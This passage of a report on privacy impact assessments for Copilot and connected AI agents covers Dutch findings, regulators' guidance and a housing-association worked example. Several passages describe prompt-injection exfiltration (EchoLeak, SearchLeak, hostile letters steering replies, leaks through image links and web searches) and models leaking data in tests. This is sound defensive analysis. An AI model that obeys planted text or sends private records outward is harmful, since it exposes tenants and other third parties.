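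Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences, by contrast, restricted Copilot after making it available as part of its Microsoft 365 package. Copilot's terms and capabilities had changed, and the university could no longer sufficiently vouch for its safe use (van Gameren (2026), in *Ik vraag dit voor een vriend*). It plans to move to EduGenAI, a service that SURF is developing with others and intends to scale up from January 2027. Rotterdam may have used a different version of Copilot from the one Privacy Company tested, but its reason applies to both, because Microsoft can change either version after it has been assessed.

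### Oversharing and prompt injection

SLM and IBD both warned about oversharing. SLM said organisations needed good access management because Copilot relies on existing permissions to find information. IBD called inadequate restrictions an important risk, especially in SharePoint, and noted that most municipalities didn't use Microsoft's tools for labelling sensitive documents. IBD also wrote that Copilot could open poorly restricted files even when the user lacked the necessary access. This conflicts with SLM's description. The problem is more likely that users have access they shouldn't have.

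Even so, oversharing was not among the four high risks of 2024 or the two medium risks that followed. SLM and SURF were negotiating with Microsoft, so it made sense to concentrate on what Microsoft could change and leave file permissions to each customer. But this makes the risk ratings a poor guide to where an institution is most likely to be harmed. Copilot could show staff a redundancy plan from an open folder on the first day of use, whereas anyone trying to identify an employee from telemetry would first need access to Microsoft's records.

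Prompt injection received less attention. Neither SLM's memo nor IBD's note mentions it, and if the assessors rated it at all, they rated it no higher than low in September 2025. By then Aim Security had published EchoLeak, the attack that stole data through an unopened email. The total was 11 in both years, with four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones in 2024, and two medium and nine low risks in 2025. This suggests that the assessors didn't add a category after EchoLeak, though they could have discussed it under an existing one.

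The assessors' methods were unlikely to reveal such a flaw. Intercepted traffic shows what Copilot sends during the tests, so it could reveal an attack only if someone put a malicious email in the test mailbox. Access requests and contracts wouldn't reveal the flaw either, because Microsoft's records of normal use don't include the thief's copy of the data. The assessors couldn't have known about EchoLeak in 2024, but researchers had already described attacks on assistants that read email in 2023.

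Some of the recommended precautions would have reduced the damage anyway. The assessors advised organisations not to give Copilot licences to accounts with access to sensitive data such as personnel files, and following that advice would have left an attacker less to steal. Blocking Bing would probably not have stopped SearchLeak, which used Bing's servers but not Copilot's web searches. Labelling confidential mail would not have protected sent messages and drafts in early 2026, when Copilot ignored their labels.

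The assessment found problems that the security companies' attacks on Copilot did not address, such as how long Microsoft kept records of people's working hours. Aim, Varonis and Cato did not examine this because they were looking for ways a thief could get data out. Microsoft says the changes it made for SLM and SURF benefit all its commercial customers, so the Dutch negotiations probably improved privacy for many people outside the Netherlands.

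### Assessments by other public bodies

Some organisations have begun by assessing their own planned use of Copilot. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2024), drafted a DPIA for its own pilot with about 30 users and planned to revise it before any wider release. A small pilot lets staff watch closely for mistakes, but a customer with so few users has little power to make Microsoft change its retention policy.

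A 245-page assessment by the Danish government's IT agency, Statens It (2026), examines particular uses, including helping officials handle citizens' cases. This makes it easier to see who a wrong answer could hurt. An error in an internal support chat might waste an employee's time, but in a citizen's case it could affect a decision about that person.

Microsoft offers public bodies a template to adapt, *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025). In *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a consultant reports mostly seeing unmodified copies of the template or internal documents with important parts missing. Even a carefully completed template can't replace the technical tests. Without them, a hospital can describe its own plans and settings but would have to rely on Microsoft's account of what the software sends and keeps.

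The Dutch update dealt with Copilot's access to mail and documents held in Microsoft's own services. Britain's National Health Service has a separate assessment for extensions to Copilot, *Data Protection Impact Assessment Copilot Extensibility*. It covers custom assistants that can connect to outside services, retrieve data and act on it, and describes rules that limit how data moves between connectors. Before connecting Copilot to a patient database run by another company, a hospital would need to assess that company's access and the new routes by which records could leave.

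## What a privacy assessment of a connected chatbot should examine

The Dutch assessors studied one product on behalf of many institutions, but each institution still had to examine its own files, staff and tasks. For example, a hypothetical housing association with 6,000 homes and 50 office staff wants an assistant that can read tenant files, read and send staff email, and search the web. Staff would use it mainly to answer letters about repairs and adaptations, such as a request for a stairlift from a tenant with multiple sclerosis.

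### When the law requires an assessment

Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a DPIA for high-risk processing. It names three kinds in particular: automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places.

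The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has drafted a standard form for these assessments. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) lists nine broader warning signs. At least four apply to the housing assistant, which handles health information, combines separate sets of data, uses new technology, and affects tenants who depend on their landlord and can't easily object. The association should therefore carry out a DPIA before switching the assistant on.

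The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, advises in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that whether an agent needs a DPIA depends on the processing and the type of agent. An assistant that only books meeting rooms might not need one. If the association already has a DPIA for its tenant records, it should review it, because its assistant changes how staff use the records.

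### Who is responsible when an agent uses several services

The association is the controller because it decides why and how to use the tenants' data, and it remains responsible when the agent does something unexpected. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of a January 2026 report on agents, points out that an agent is not a legal entity, even if an organisation tries to blame it for errors.

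The AEPD suggests working out the other organisations' roles by asking what the relationship would be if an employee used the same service without an agent. A company that supplies the assistant and handles tenants' data only on the association's instructions is a processor, as is a translation service that receives a tenant's letter. A local council that receives the stairlift application for its own decision is a separate controller. A website that supplies a shop's opening hours, and can't link the request to anyone, has no role under data protection law.

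One company can have more than one role. If the assistant's supplier also trains its own models on the association's chats, it is using the data for its own purpose, which needs a separate legal justification. Microsoft, for example, was a processor for most of Copilot but a controller for Bing. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) recommends settling these roles at every layer of an agent and stating in the contracts who handles security, breaches and people's requests about their data.

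### How much weight the official guidance carries

Unlike the GDPR, none of the guidance on chatbots and agents is binding. The EDPB's form is also optional, according to CADE Project's *The European Data Protection Board introduces template*. The EDPB invited comments on the draft form until 9 June 2026, after which national regulators are to adopt the final version or make their own forms compatible with it.

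The EDPB also commissioned a longer guide to the risks of language models, *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025). It describes how to identify risks, estimate their probability and severity, choose safeguards and judge what risk remains. One of its three worked examples is an assistant for travel and scheduling. The guide gives Barberá's views, which are not necessarily the EDPB's, and is meant to complement a DPIA, not replace it.

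Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025) wrote *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. The committee for the Council's data protection treaty endorsed the report, but the opinions are again the authors' own. The report distinguishes risks in the model from risks in the system around it. One example of a model risk is a chatbot that accused a German journalist of crimes he had only reported on. The housing association can do little about such an error except choose another model, but it controls most of the system, including which files the assistant reads, who uses it and where its messages go.

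The DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) is joint advice on RAG from German federal and state regulators. Because these regulators enforce the law, a German organisation would need a good reason to ignore it. However, it assumes the whole system runs on the organisation's own computers, so its more reassuring conclusions apply less well to a hosted assistant.

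The British and Spanish documents on agents are more tentative. The ICO describes its report as "early thoughts", and Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the report is expressly not guidance. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the ICO is also developing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. That code should carry more weight. The AEPD calls its document an introductory study. For help with internal governance, the AEPD refers readers to existing frameworks such as Singapore's framework for agents, which has no legal force in Europe.

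The regulators differ most on web search. An organisation that adds outside sources to a RAG system must check that they are lawful to use, suitable and accurate, and the DSK considers that web search generally fails this test. The AEPD would allow outside services if the organisation approves them in advance and filters what goes in and out. The ICO recommends choosing an agent's tools and databases carefully but does not rule out web search.

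The DSK thinks RAG can make sensitive data such as health records easier to protect, because software can restrict each employee to certain documents but can't restrict access to facts inside a model. The AEPD pays more attention to what happens after an agent reads a document and begins calling other services. The AEPD's concern is more pressing for the housing association, because its assistant would also send email.

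### What each connection is for

A purpose such as "helping staff with their work" is too broad to rule anything out. The ICO warns that organisations may define purposes this broadly to cover whatever an agent might do. The association could write "drafting replies to tenants about repairs and adaptations" instead, and ask, for each connection, which of those replies the chatbot could not draft without it. The EDPB's form also calls for evidence that the design works and is the least intrusive option, including the alternatives considered.

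The assistant needs repair histories and adaptation requests from the tenant files, but not rent arrears or disputes between neighbours. It needs the shared repairs mailbox, but not 50 personal ones. Staff want web search mainly to check the rules on grants. The AEPD discusses almost the same case and concludes that an agent answering questions about regulations doesn't need web access if it has an up-to-date collection of the regulations. A small library of official pages would also avoid the DSK's objection.

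A narrow answer can sometimes replace a document. The AEPD gives the example of asking the organiser whether an employee is on a guest list instead of downloading everyone's names. The housing assistant could likewise query whether a tenant is exempt from a charge and receive only "yes" or "no" from the rent system.

The ICO says organisations should not give agents information "just because it might be useful in the future". Staff may object that an assistant with more context gives better answers, as some of the people the ICO consulted argued, and this is often true. But the association can add a connection later if it finds a task that needs one, whereas it can't recall information that has already spread.

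### Whose data the assistant could reach

The file on the tenant who wants a stairlift might contain her diagnosis, the name of her daughter's school, a doctor's letter and a neighbour's complaint about noise. The mailbox might contain a worried message from her sister. None of these people uses the assistant, and most won't know it exists.

A list of database fields won't show all this, because staff can type anything into a notes field. The association should open a random sample of perhaps 50 files and record whose information is in them. It should also look for cases where a single disclosure would be disastrous. For example, some tenants will have moved to escape a violent partner, who could use a leaked address to find them. The assistant should have no access to these tenants' files, however well it performs in tests.

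Even without access to medical letters, an assistant can infer health information, such as a disability, from details like a widened doorway, a wet room and a reserved parking space. The ICO advises organisations to assess whether an agent could draw such conclusions. If it could, the organisation needs a legal basis for using the inferred data and must tell people that the agent may infer it, or it can use technical controls to restrict the agent.

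The EDPB's form covers harm from accidents and attacks separately from the effects of a system that works as planned. If the assistant reads every message in the repairs mailbox, it intrudes on the senders' privacy every day, even if nothing leaks. The association has to show that the benefit to tenants, such as faster repairs, justifies that intrusion. The form also has a section for the views of the people affected, and a tenants' panel might raise concerns that the staff missed.

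### Following one request through the system

The association can trace the stairlift request from the tenant's letter to the reply. The table shows the flows in the original plan, who could receive the data, and what the association might change.

| Flow | Personal data | Possible recipients | Change before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant file to model | Repairs, household, diagnosis, neighbours' complaints | Officer, assistant's supplier, model's provider | Supply only repair records and the adaptation required |
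| Incoming email to model | Messages from tenants, relatives and doctors | The same | Connect only the repairs mailbox |
| Model to outgoing email | Anything in the context window | Tenant, contractor, or a wrong or hostile address | Let the assistant draft but not send |
| Model to web search | Perhaps the tenant's illness, street or name | Search company, websites opened | Replace with a library of official pages |
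| Answer to officer's screen | Anything written into a link or image address | Any site the browser contacts | Block outside images and links |
| Task to memory | Facts from the case | Staff working on other cases | Turn memory off |
| Task to logs | Requests, retrieved text, drafts | IT staff, suppliers | Keep full text for 90 days in the association's own log |

Two of these flows bring in text from outsiders. Anyone can email the repairs mailbox, and the tenant files contain letters and attachments that outsiders sent, so those files are untrusted even though they sit on an internal system. The AEPD describes attacks in which hostile text enters early and passes through several steps, until the agent no longer tracks its source. For example, a hostile letter filed in March could affect a reply written in June.

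In the original plan, the assistant reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send messages. Under Meta's Rule of Two, an assistant should not combine all three without supervision, and the AEPD adopts the rule as a minimum for security. Letting the assistant only draft email removes the most obvious way for data to leave. Data can also leave through web searches and image addresses, so the table includes changes to those too. The AEPD regards every call to an internet service as a partial output of the agent, which the user may never see.

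The officer who sends the reply is an important safeguard. According to the AEPD, a reviewer needs suitable training, the relevant information, the authority to change the result and enough time. An officer who gives each of 40 drafts 15 seconds is likely to miss a sentence about a neighbour. The AEPD also warns organisations against blaming the reviewer for faults in the design.

### Memory, logs, tokens and suppliers

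An agent's memory can be one shared store or separate stores for each purpose, case and user. The AEPD warns that a shared store can carry one person's information into another's case. The association could separate the memory by tenant, but it hardly needs memory because the tenant file already records what happened.

Logs are harder to do without, because after a leak the association would need to know which files the assistant opened and what it wrote. But a complete log duplicates the private data and can also show how quickly each officer works. The AEPD recommends that the model keep no record of the text it handles, and that the organisation log content separately for each purpose. The association could then let only two named people read these logs, and delete the logged text after 90 days. It would still have to check what its suppliers keep.

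The assessment should list each token separately, along with who holds it, what it can read, when it expires and who can revoke it. As with Drift, testing the assistant's answers would not reveal this risk.

The association should also list every company that handles the data, including the supplier's own suppliers and any outside the EU. The AEPD observes that online services often change their terms, and even what they provide, without notice. The contract should therefore require advance notice of changes. If a large supplier refuses, the association can at least compare the terms with a saved copy every month.

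### Correcting and deleting information

The ICO describes a lettings company whose agent judges a potential tenant using incorrect information. If the agent has drawn on many sources and made its own inferences, the company may struggle to find the original mistake and everything that followed from it. The housing association could face the same problem if someone recorded a neighbour's debt in the wrong file.

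If the assistant searches a separate index, an organisation that corrects a file also needs to correct the index. The DSK notes that an organisation can find and delete individual entries in the index, but considers the problem of upholding people's rights over data inside the model largely unsolved. That is a strong reason to let the model read tenants' records only when needed and never to train it on them.

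The association can test deletion with an invented tenant. Staff would add an unusual detail to her record, such as a pet tortoise called Admiral, and use the assistant on her case. They would then delete the record, search for "Admiral" in the index, the memory and the logs, and ask the assistant about her. Emails already sent will still contain the detail. For the same reason, when the association corrects an error in a real tenant's record, it should also tell anyone who received the error.

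### What to test, and how to read a leak rate

Before launch, the association can run the assistant on copies of its systems filled with invented tenants. The AEPD recommends "golden" tests, which are fixed sets of tasks with known correct results, repeatable after every change. Some tasks should be ordinary, with private facts planted where the assistant will see them, and others should include hostile letters. Testers should inspect the network traffic as well as the drafts, to confirm that data goes only to the destinations listed in the assessment.

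Suppose the tests with ordinary tasks suggest that the assistant leaks something in 0.1% of them. If $p$ is the leak rate per task, and the tasks are independent, the chance that none of $n$ tasks leaks is $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For 1,000 tasks, this is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. At 40 tasks a day, the staff would reach 1,000 in five weeks and 10,000 in a year of 250 working days.

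| Leak rate per task | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

An assessment that finds no leaks can be equally misleading. An assistant that leaks in 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tests without a leak, because $0.99^{300}\approx0.05$. So 300 tests without a leak rule out a rate of 1% or more with about 95% confidence, but the true rate could still be 0.5%, which would mean about 50 leaks a year at 10,000 tasks a year. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% or more with the same confidence takes about 3,000 tests without a leak.

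The formula also assumes that leaks in different tasks are independent, which is rarely true. Suppose the assistant always leaks from 1% of the files, because of how someone wrote the notes, and never from the rest. If staff carry out 100 tasks, each on a randomly chosen file, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. If all 100 tasks concern the same randomly chosen file, the chance is 1%, but if one task leaks, they all do. Either way, the average is one leak per 100 tasks. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 leaked repeatedly on the same tasks, which fits this pattern.

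The leak rate can also change. The AEPD warns that errors compound as a task takes more steps, and that a small difference, such as a delayed reply from another service, can lead an agent to take different steps. If each step has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, a five-step task has about a 0.5% chance and a 20-step task about 2%. A rate measured on short letters may therefore be too low for long cases.

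Attacks don't have a fixed success rate, because an attacker, unlike a tenant writing an ordinary letter, can adapt to the assistant's weaknesses. The attacker can try 50 wordings, discard those that fail and send the best one to every housing association that uses the same product. A 1% success rate in testing describes only the attacks tested, on that day. The association should assume that an attack will eventually work and plan around what data it could reach and where it could send that data. The AEPD similarly advises organisations to accept that failures will happen and to design for them.

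A single leak rate also gives a leaked boiler inspection date the same weight as the leaked address of someone in hiding. The association should report results separately for each kind of information and set stricter limits where disclosure could do more harm. If the risk remains high after all the safeguards, the GDPR requires the association to consult the regulator before starting.

### After launch

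Monitoring works best when the association knows what normal use looks like. If a repair letter usually requires one or two files, software could alert someone when the agent opens five and stop it at ten. The AEPD calls such automatic stops "circuit breakers". Someone must also be able to revoke the tokens at night or during a holiday, and staff need an easy way to report a strange draft. A second reader should check a sample of letters, because an officer who missed a leak won't report it.

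The EDPB's form lists two reasons to reassess an existing system, which are a change in the processing and a change in the organisation or society around it. The housing association should carry out a new review after any of the following events.

| Event | What to examine again |
|---|---|
| Staff request a new connection | Need, data reached, new inputs and exits |
| The supplier replaces the model | All the tests, before staff use the new version |
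| The supplier changes its terms or subcontractors | Roles, training, storage and transfers abroad |
| Managers want to rank housing applicants | The whole assessment, since the purpose is new and the decisions are serious |
| The association takes over a women's refuge | Which files to exclude, and the harm from a leak |
| Researchers publish an attack on the product | Whether it works here, with the affected connection off in the meantime |

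The AEPD recommends that organisations control when updates take effect and keep the ability to return to the previous version. A customer of a hosted service often can't do either. In that case, the association should rerun a short set of tests every night and suspend the assistant if the results worsen.

### Are assessments just paperwork?

A fair criticism of an assessment is that it describes a system that will soon have changed. The AEPD acknowledges that advance checks become less reliable when the same input can lead an agent to act differently over time. Barberá and Popa-Fabre interviewed companies, regulators and researchers, who described fragmented processes and few formal privacy assessments of language models. An organisation can also complete a form without learning anything. According to Rijo's *DPIA* (2026), FC Barcelona rated 14 of the 17 risks in a DPIA as low and still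 received a fine under Article 35.

That fine also suggests that filling in the form doesn't satisfy the law if the assessment is poor. The AEPD warns against "checkbox security", which means accumulating safeguards without evidence that they work. It wants organisations to automate their checks along with the work itself, so that the evidence stays current as the software changes.

The objection is strongest for findings about how a model behaves, since a leak rate measured in March may be worthless after an update in April. It is much weaker for decisions about access. If the refuge addresses were never in the assistant's index, no new model can retrieve them from there, and an assistant without permission to send email doesn't gain it by becoming more capable. An assessment can also lead a company to change its product. After the Dutch findings, for example, Microsoft limited how long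 it kept diagnostic records.

Cost is a harder problem. An association with 50 office staff can't run thousands of tests or intercept network traffic as the Dutch assessors did. It could share the work with other landlords, or follow the AEPD's advice to begin with low-risk tasks and systems that similar organisations have already tried. It can also reduce the testing needed by connecting the chatbot to fewer sources and tools. Without web search, for example, it has no search queries to inspect and no hostile web pages to test against.
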